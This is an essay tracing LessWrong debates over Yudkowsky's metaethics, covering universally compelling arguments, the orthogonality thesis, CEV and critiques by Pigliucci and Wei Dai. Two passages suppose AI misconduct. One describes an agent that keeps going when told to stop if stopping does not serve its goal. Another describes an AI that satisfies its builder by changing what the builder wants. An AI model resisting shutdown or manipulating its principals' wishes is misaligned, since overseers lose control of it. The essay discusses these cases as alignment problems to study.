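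If TheOtherDave is right, we have to remove the equals signs, but the complaint still applies. CEV would then only approximate the enormous computation that Yudkowsky thinks "right" refers to. If we replace CEV with that computation in (1), komponisto can still ask for the general rule.

TheOtherDave also thought that Yudkowsky was answering people who share the pebblesorters' optimism about clever machines, and that this was why he spent so long denying that human CEV is everyone's morality.

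### Arguments for every possible mind

Yudkowsky's main answer to these readers is *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008). He considers all the minds that someone could specify in a trillion bits or less. A claim about every such mind has about two to the trillionth power chances to be false, so we should expect any argument, however convincing, to fail to persuade at least one of them.

He then describes how to build one. Suppose a mind accepts an argument, and a particular transistor in it outputs +3 volts at the moment of acceptance. We can build a nearly identical mind with a trapdoor under the transistor and a little grey man who climbs out at that moment and sets the output to −3 volts. The laws of physics allow this. For the argument to convince this mind too, a little blue woman whom nobody built into the system would have to appear and strangle the grey man. Yudkowsky concludes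 that whether an argument compels a mind depends on how the mind works, and therefore that no moral principle is so good that every AI must arrive at it unaided.

In Hallquist's thread, byrnema mostly agreed that there were no universally compelling arguments but still wished there were, and the essays hadn't removed that wish. Hallquist answered that Yudkowsky's claim also covers mathematics and science, so if it doesn't make those any less objective, it shouldn't threaten morality either. byrnema replied, "Waah? Of course there are universally compelling arguments in math and science."

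Hallquist took this to be a gap in the essay, which he found short on concrete examples. On 5 November 2013, a week after his first post, he supplied some in *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science*. His first example is a mind that rejects modus ponens, the rule that lets us conclude B from "if A then B" and A. He takes it from Lewis Carroll's dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise, in which the tortoise asks Achilles to imagine someone who accepts both premises but not the conclusion. Achilles adds a third premise, that if the first two are true, then so is the conclusion. But someone could accept that too and still refuse to conclude B, and the same is true however many premises Achilles adds, so premises cannot replace the rule.

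Other minds expect the future to be unlike the past. If asked why they keep reasoning in a way that has never worked, they will answer that its past failures are a reason to expect it to work next time.

The last kind of mind never learns, which Hallquist illustrates with an example from Yudkowsky. A monkey fills an urn with ten balls, choosing each one independently, red with probability 1/4 and white with probability 3/4. You know this, and you draw three balls without putting them back. Even if all three are red, the probability that the fourth is red is still 1/4, because the monkey chose each ball independently.

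The probability that the fourth ball is red is still 1/4. The probability that four particular balls are all red is (1/4)⁴, and dividing that by (1/4)³, the probability that the first three are, gives 1/4. The monkey chose each ball separately, so the colors of the first three give no information about the fourth. If you had instead started by thinking every number of red balls from none to ten was equally likely, three reds in a row would have raised your estimate for the fourth to 4/5.

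With this urn, 1/4 is the right answer, because you know about the monkey. But we can imagine a mind that approaches everything this way, as if no observation could bear on any other. It could watch the sun rise every day for a thousand years and be no more confident that it would rise tomorrow. It applies the rules of probability correctly, but it started with assumptions from which nobody could learn anything.

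Hallquist then turned to young-earth creationists. There may or may not be real creationists whom no evidence could persuade, but such minds are certainly possible, and nobody concludes from this that the Earth has no definite age. He thought we should be equally relaxed about minds that no moral argument could move.

### Two senses of "universally"

The leading reply was that Hallquist and the people he was answering meant different things by "universally compelling". Hallquist had shown that no argument would convince every possible mind, let alone a rock. The people who were bothered had in mind an argument that would convince every sufficiently sane and intelligent mind. Arguments for relativity and quantum mechanics probably would, but no argument would make a sane and intelligent paperclipper value life or justice.

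byrnema confirmed this. In the discussion under the new post, byrnema agreed with Hallquist on his definition, but had never understood the phrase that way, and had taken it to be about minds that reason soundly.

Said Achmiz suspected a trick in the word "sane". If it just means that a mind uses modus ponens and learns from experience, then of course every sane mind accepts the arguments that depend on those things. You could show in the same way that every mind finds ice cream delicious, by refusing to call anything a mind unless it does. Tyrrell McAllister replied that a sane and intelligent mind is one that tends to reach true conclusions from a wide variety of evidence, and that modus ponens isn't part of this definition, though we believe it helps.

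Another commenter asked whether the paperclipper also failed this test, since it gets morality wrong. Someone replied, "Clippy knows what is moral and what isn't. He just doesn't care." When someone suggested that a creationist might not care either, another reader pointed out that a creationist is mistaken about where the Earth came from.

The creationist's mistake may do him very little harm in daily life, but a mind that gets all of physics wrong will fail at almost anything it tries. A mind that wants food but expects the future to be unlike the past will keep looking where it has never found any. Nearly every goal gives a mind a reason to learn how the world works, so minds with very different goals should end up with much the same physics. But a paperclipper that ignores morality still gets its paperclips, and caring about morality wouldn't get it more of anything it wants.

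Hallquist seems to have seen the problem quickly. He added a note to his post wondering whether some people who said the lack of universally compelling arguments bothered them were really bothered by the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Stuart Armstrong's *General purpose intelligence* (2012), which credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with formalizing the thesis, defends it against the instinct that a smart enough AI would figure out the right morality and everything would be fine.

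nshepperd gave a short argument for the thesis under Hallquist's post. Suppose you have a program that can work out which actions lead to which outcomes. You can then write an agent that picks whatever action leads to an outcome of your choice, and the choice can be anything. If you tell the agent to stop, it will work out what happens if it stops, and carry on if stopping doesn't lead to the outcome. Improving its predictions makes it better at reaching the outcome and gives it no reason to want a different one.

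Some moral realists reject the thesis for this reason. *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, a later essay on the same question, argues that intelligent agents tend to have true beliefs, including true moral beliefs, and that believing something to be wrong is a very good reason not to do it. Yudkowsky can accept all of this argument except the last step, since on his theory a belief about what is right motivates only those who already care about it.

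Other realists ask for less. TheAncientGeek had met someone on LessWrong who thought the lack of universally compelling arguments decisively refuted moral realism, but said that no serious realist expects to persuade the insane or the very unintelligent. On this view, moral truths only have to be ones that "suitably motivated and equipped people" could discover for themselves, as they can discover mathematical truths. Yudkowsky's theory may well meet this standard, because he can exclude the paperclipper as not suitably motivated. But the only motivation a mathematician needs to be convinced by a proof is wanting to know whether the theorem is true. A paperclipper could want to know the truth about morality, learn it, and be no more inclined to act on it.

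So the parallel with science doesn't give byrnema what they wanted. In the first thread, byrnema had said that it seemed inherently right for there to be an objective morality, and that "it just happens to be apparently false in this universe, for now". Hallquist's examples make it easier to see why no argument could move every possible mind, but they don't help someone who wanted an argument that would move every reasonable mind, because Yudkowsky doesn't think such an argument exists.

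## How Yudkowsky explained the failure and tried again

No comment in Hallquist's thread appears under Yudkowsky's name. The commenter buybuydandavis found it peculiar that people were debating what Yudkowsky had concluded while he was "wandering about here somewhere". But Yudkowsky had discussed the failure several times before 2013, in comments and follow-up essays, and had offered more than one explanation for it.

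### The first retries

The earliest complaint came in the comments under *The Meaning of Right*. Robin Hanson, an economist who also wrote for Overcoming Bias, said that people expect even intellectuals who write long books to state their core claims in a few sentences, and asked Yudkowsky to do the same. Yudkowsky agreed that the theory needed a summary but thought it wiser to write first and summarize afterward, because otherwise he was "never quite sure what there is to summarize". That is a reasonable way to write, but people who read a series as it comes out have to guess which parts will matter.

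In the same reply he wrote that there should be a separate word for the subset of our values that concern other people and that we expect others to share. Our other values sometimes outweigh these. He added that people often call this subset "morality", but that doing so would be confusing. Two years later a reader thanked him for the comment, saying it had somehow cleared up the last of their confusion. But the reader concluded that morality was of course a subset of our values, which is the usage Yudkowsky had warned against.

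Yudkowsky tried again on 8 August 2008, ten days after *The Meaning of Right*, with *Morality as Fixed Computation*. The philosopher Toby Ord had reread the earlier essay and summarized it in one line: "I should X" means that I would attempt to X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky opened the new essay with this summary and the remark, "Toby's a pro, so if he didn't get it, I'd better try again."

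Ord's version makes the answer depend on what the speaker would want. Someone who has taken the murder pill might still want to kill after learning every fact, and Ord's summary then implies that he should. Yudkowsky's new explanation, which he said was closer to how he had reached the view, starts with an AI whose builder tries to give it the principle "Do what I want." Like a machine told to bring about whatever people value, this AI could comply by changing what the builder wants, unless the principle refers to a fixed standard. The example shows why the pill matters to an engineer, though it could seem like a mere philosophical puzzle in the earlier essay.

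By 19 August he was "pondering the unexpectedly large inferential distances at work here", meaning the number of steps between what his readers already knew and what he was trying to tell them. He had thought the prerequisites were already covered. In *You Provably Can't Trust Yourself* he suggested that readers were confusing levels, and he used a theorem about arithmetic to explain what he meant.

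Peano arithmetic, or PA, is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Löb's theorem says that if PA proves "if PA proves S, then S", then PA proves S. So if PA could prove "if PA proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it would also prove 0 = 1. This means that if PA is consistent, it can't prove that everything it proves is true. We can safely add an axiom saying that whatever PA proves is true, because that axiom covers only PA's proofs and not those of the larger system it creates. But if we add an axiom saying that whatever the larger system itself proves is true, that system will prove everything, including 0 = 1.

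The moral counterpart is the difference between using a standard and believing that its judgments must be right because the standard is yours. According to the wiki summary in LessWrong's rerun of *You Provably Can't Trust Yourself*, people should trust their thoughts because trustworthy rules generated them, and not merely because they think them. *The Meaning of Right* has a better example for people who don't know logic. A man says that interracial marriage disgusts him and that this is his moral intuition. Yudkowsky answers that there is no general rule that we should obey our intuitions. The man has only mentioned his intuition. Someone who argues that the marriage hurts nobody if both parties consent is using an intuition, and we can weigh that argument against others.

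A reader who confuses the two levels will take Yudkowsky to be saying that whatever we end up approving of is right. This is a real mistake, and close to Ord's, but it is less convincing as an explanation of the whole failure. One reader told Yudkowsky that he had an objection and didn't think it came from mixing levels. In 2011 the commenter who praised Chappell's summary similarly wrote that sophisticated readers could tell the levels apart and still find the theory too relativist.

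### The replies to Muehlhauser

In January 2011, Muehlhauser asked for help understanding where Yudkowsky stood in the standard debates, such as those over cognitivism and motivation. Yudkowsky replied that the closest view he had found in standard philosophy was called "moral functionalism" or "analytical descriptivism".

Moral functionalism comes from the philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit. On their view, "right" gets its meaning from the whole network of common beliefs about it, for example that we should keep promises and that killing is usually wrong. The word refers to whatever best fits that network once people have criticized and improved it. As in Yudkowsky's theory, people can use the standard competently without being able to state it. Jackson also assumed that people's improved moral opinions would converge, and allowed that a kind of relativism would follow if they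 didn't. The label would have been useful in 2008 because philosophers could have inferred from it roughly what Yudkowsky's theory was and where it was vulnerable to objections.

On cognitivism, Yudkowsky said that moral claims are true or false, but that people don't all refer to the same facts when they say "should", which creates an illusion of disagreement. On motivation, he asked Muehlhauser to imagine three equally hungry people who have worked equally hard for a pie. He said that Muehlhauser would find it compelling that a third each is an equal division, and that "fairness" is Muehlhauser's name for the facts he finds compelling in such cases.

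Someone in the discussion asked whether anything except Gary's preferences could justify saying what Gary should do, in Gary's own sense of "should". Yudkowsky thought the question was badly formed. He argued that when Gary asks what is right, Gary is asking something like what would help people have more fun, not what would match the current preferences in his brain. Yudkowsky's proof was that Gary would refuse a pill that changed those preferences.

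Muehlhauser answered that he still hadn't had his "Aha!" moment, and listed what he thought he understood. Yudkowsky accepted the first four points, including that human values are too complex to reduce to any simple function and that changing your metaethics need not change how you behave. He called the fifth, that nothing is fundamentally moral, "questionable", and asked what it would be like if something were. If nobody could say, he argued, the phrase was confused rather than false. He compared this to looking for fundamental morality in the wrong closet, rather than looking in the right one and finding it empty. He also asked whether a heap of five pebbles is intrinsically prime, or whether something outside the heap gives it that property.

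People with very different metaethical theories could accept the two points. The fifth was a better test, but Yudkowsky replied to it mostly with questions. The answer he wanted seems to be that the heap is prime whatever anyone thinks of it, and that only some minds care. Muehlhauser would have had to work this out from the pebble example. In the end, Chappell's comment made sense of the theory for him. LessWrong users upvoted the comment heavily, though one later pointed out that Yudkowsky had never explicitly endorsed it.

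In February Yudkowsky wrote to Muehlhauser, who was planning his own work on metaethics, that he wasn't sure what to do about "the partial failure of the metaethics sequence". It seemed to him that Muehlhauser was setting out to resolve confusions that he had already resolved and written up, "and then only some people got the writeup". He didn't think Muehlhauser should spend years on this, and offered to talk by video or in person. He wrote that people can be stuck on confusions of this sort for decades or get past them in seconds. He compared the work to realigning a car's wheels, not finding the Lost Ark.

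The comparison suits readers who are confused, but not those who understand the theory and think it is false. An author who expects his answer to clear up a confusion will be tempted to treat every remaining doubt as further confusion.

Yudkowsky's organization, then called the Singularity Institute, still needed a way to extract an extrapolated volition from "the giant mess that is a human mind". He classed this as a moral question that takes good metaethics for granted. But if a person's final values depend on the order in which she hears the arguments, as Jane's might, then whoever chooses the order also helps choose what "right" refers to. Yudkowsky could reply that we should choose the order by our present moral standards, since we have no others, but even if he is right, the meaning of "right" is still partly open, and an AI would have to act on it.

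### The second attempt

In December 2012 Yudkowsky published a new version of the theory in *By Which It May Be Judged*. In its example, three people come across an unclaimed pie at the same moment. Zaire wants all of it, Yancy thinks a third each is fair, and Xannon thinks fairness means taking equal account of everyone's ideas about what is fair. Yudkowsky says that if nothing else is relevant, fairness reduces to splitting the pie into equal parts, so each person should get a third whatever Zaire thinks.

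In harder cases, people can make the moral equivalent of a multiplication error. Suppose there is only enough pie to keep one of the three alive. Someone who still insists on equal slices has misapplied the idea of equity, because all three will starve, while flipping a three-sided coin for the whole pie would give each a one-in-three chance of surviving.

He had already used a pie as an example in 2008 and 2011. The main change was that he now described everything in terms of physics and logic. He argued that no physical change to the world could make it right to slaughter babies, even if a great stone tablet of morality existed and somebody rewrote it. If we can't imagine any arrangement of matter in which a claim is false, the claim is a logical one. On this account, rightness is a logical function that we apply to physical facts. This presentation is simpler than the planning machine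 of 2008, and readers already have some idea of what physics and logic are.

Yudkowsky was impatient with the term "rigid designation", which had helped Hallquist and Larks. He wrote that his picture of what exists had no room for "physics, logic, plus designation", and that he didn't much want to discuss rigid designation unless someone reduced it to something else. He was right that designation isn't a third kind of stuff alongside physics and logic, but the term describes how a word attaches to a thing, which many of his readers had misunderstood.

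The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci soon reviewed the essay in *LessWrong on morality and logic* (2013). He called much of what interests LessWrong borderline pseudoscience, but he thought that this time Yudkowsky "got it largely right". He accepted the verdict about the pie but objected to Yudkowsky's conclusion that morality is logic "all the way down". Logic needs axioms to start from, he argued, and nothing in logic or physics makes life and consciousness better than paperclips. He thought that Yudkowsky had sneaked in this preference, and that it really comes from the biology of conscious social animals.

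ianpollock, the first commenter on Pigliucci's blog, suspected that Pigliucci and Yudkowsky disagreed less than Pigliucci supposed. Yudkowsky, ianpollock suggested, would say that biology explains why humans care about this logical function and not the paperclip one. Pigliucci replied that nobody could coherently say that after claiming that morality was logic all the way down.

ianpollock was right about the theory, on which human nature explains why we have the standard we do but isn't part of it. But Pigliucci's reading of the sentence was a natural one, since a person who says "ALL the way down", in capitals, seems to be claiming that logic chooses the axioms too. Ord had put human desires inside the standard, and now Pigliucci thought that Yudkowsky had left human nature out of the explanation altogether.

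Within days, Wei Dai published a different objection. *Morality Isn't Logical* argued that systems of logic have a concept of proof and a reliable way to check proofs, while moral reasoning has neither, and people constantly meet one moral argument with another that reverses it. Pigliucci answered that logic also includes inductive and probabilistic reasoning, and that climate change isn't doubtful just because some people deny it. This doesn't help much, because scientists have agreed methods for studying the climate, and Wei Dai's complaint was that morality has no such method. His argument weakens the comparison with multiplication, where two people who get different answers can redo the calculation. It doesn't show that Yudkowsky's function doesn't exist, since a function can have a definite output that nobody knows how to check.

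In October 2013, Muehlhauser wrote in Hallquist's thread that he was still confused, and he named the new essay as well as the old ones. The second version also lacked the argument for convergence that he had found missing from the first. The example of three people who simply find a pie is poorly suited to making that argument, because most readers already agree about how to divide the pie.

### What the theory was for

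Under Hallquist's post, cousin_it asked him to begin any new explanation with how metaethics could affect the design of a Friendly AI. That would ensure "that we're answering questions that need answering and aren't just confusions about words". TheOtherDave replied that someone who wants to build a system that behaves morally should presumably understand what moral practice presupposes, just as someone who builds a tunnelling machine should understand tunnelling. He wasn't sure the work on LessWrong had served any purpose beyond rhetoric. V_V thought that talk of "morality" and "friendliness" treated machines too much like people, and that safety engineering was a better framework.

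Neither of them named a design choice that metaethics would change. Yudkowsky had named one in 2008, the choice between giving an AI a fixed standard and telling it to do whatever its builder wants at the time. If the series had begun with that choice, cousin_it might not have needed to ask.

People could also try to leave metaethics to an AI. *Is metaethics unnecessary given intent aligned AI* describes how its author came to doubt that people must solve metaethics before they build transformative AI. If an AI reliably tries to do what its operators intend, and is at least as good at metaethics as they are, they can tell it to work out metaethics for them. Yudkowsky had once tried something similar, and said in a later comment that his attempt had failed. In that comment he called metaethics "a solved problem" and asked what the odds were that someone who still found it a deep mystery could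 write an AI that would work it out.

The two cases differ because an AI that already follows its operators' intentions has a goal before it does any philosophy. But it could still satisfy those intentions by changing what the operators intend, so its designers would need at least the part of Yudkowsky's theory that deals with the pill.

Wei Dai thinks that confidence like Yudkowsky's did lasting damage. In 2025 he listed some of Yudkowsky's early influences on AI alignment that he considered harmful and that he thought persisted. One was the belief that metaethics is solved, which left decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, as the most important open philosophical problem. Another was the belief that academic philosophers aren't very good at their jobs and that alignment researchers can do the philosophy themselves as they go.

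Wei Dai gave his reasons in *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics*, published that November. As an intern in the cryptography department of a large software company, he had to attack a random number generator that someone in another department had invented and planned to use in a product. He had no experience with this kind of code-breaking, but he quickly found a way to predict the generator's output, and the inventor gave it up. Cryptographers have many experiences like this, so they tell people not to "roll your own crypto". Philosophers seldom get such a clear refutation, because when they show that a theory implies something strange, its author can always accept the implication.

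Wei Dai objects to building a highly consequential system on a metaethical theory before it has been extensively reviewed and there is consensus that it is sound, though he doesn't object to people inventing such theories. In the comments he also gave the kind of answer cousin_it had wanted. If moral realism is true, aligning an AI with human values is pointless, and its designers should enable it to discover and follow moral truths. If realism is false, that design would be disastrous. If moral claims can't be true or false, people can't be wrong about their values, and an AI doesn't need to help them reflect. But if people can be wrong, an AI that doesn't help them reflect would be disastrous. He suspects that many researchers assume something like the third view without noticing. *Reminder morality is unsolved* describes others who openly make a similar assumption, reasoning that because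 realism is false, it is fine to give people straightforward power over the future.

One reader asked what people could do other than devise their own metaethics. Wei Dai suggested looking for AI designs that lead to an acceptable outcome under every metaethical position people now hold. If that was too hard, he suggested telling company boards and governments so and supporting a pause in AI development. Another reader wrote that LessWrong is more like the community of cryptographers than the engineers who use their work, and that researchers who followed the advice not to devise their own metaethics would stop inventing anything. Wei Dai pointed to a footnote in which he had said new ideas were welcome.

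A third reader asked how far the analogy went, since cryptography has well-tested algorithms to fall back on and metaethics has none. Wei Dai replied that the analogy was about how easily people become overconfident in both fields. That is a fair defence of the analogy, but it weakens the advice, because an AI developer who gives up his own metaethics, unlike an engineer who gives up his own algorithm, has nothing to put in its place. In a related discussion, someone argued that even a large international project to build such an AI would "still be rolling its own metaethics (at best!)".

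Other replies questioned how much depends on metaethics. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, argued that metaethics can't be cleanly separated from decision theory and that the field needs one theory of agents to cover both. Another commenter noted that Yudkowsky had since turned from an AI that would act on humanity's extrapolated volition to one with a limited task, such as enforcing a ban on further AI development, which would need little metaethics. Wei Dai accepted part of this, writing that he would press the point about metaethics a bit less against a plan of that kind.

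Yudkowsky doesn't appear to have answered the post, in which Wei Dai suggests that a person with a confident philosophical view should ask, "If I'm truly right why can't I convince most others of this?" Yudkowsky had remarked in 2011 that only some people understood the write-up. That would be a good answer in Ord's case but not in Chappell's, because Chappell had explained the theory to Muehlhauser better than Yudkowsky had and still thought it was wrong.
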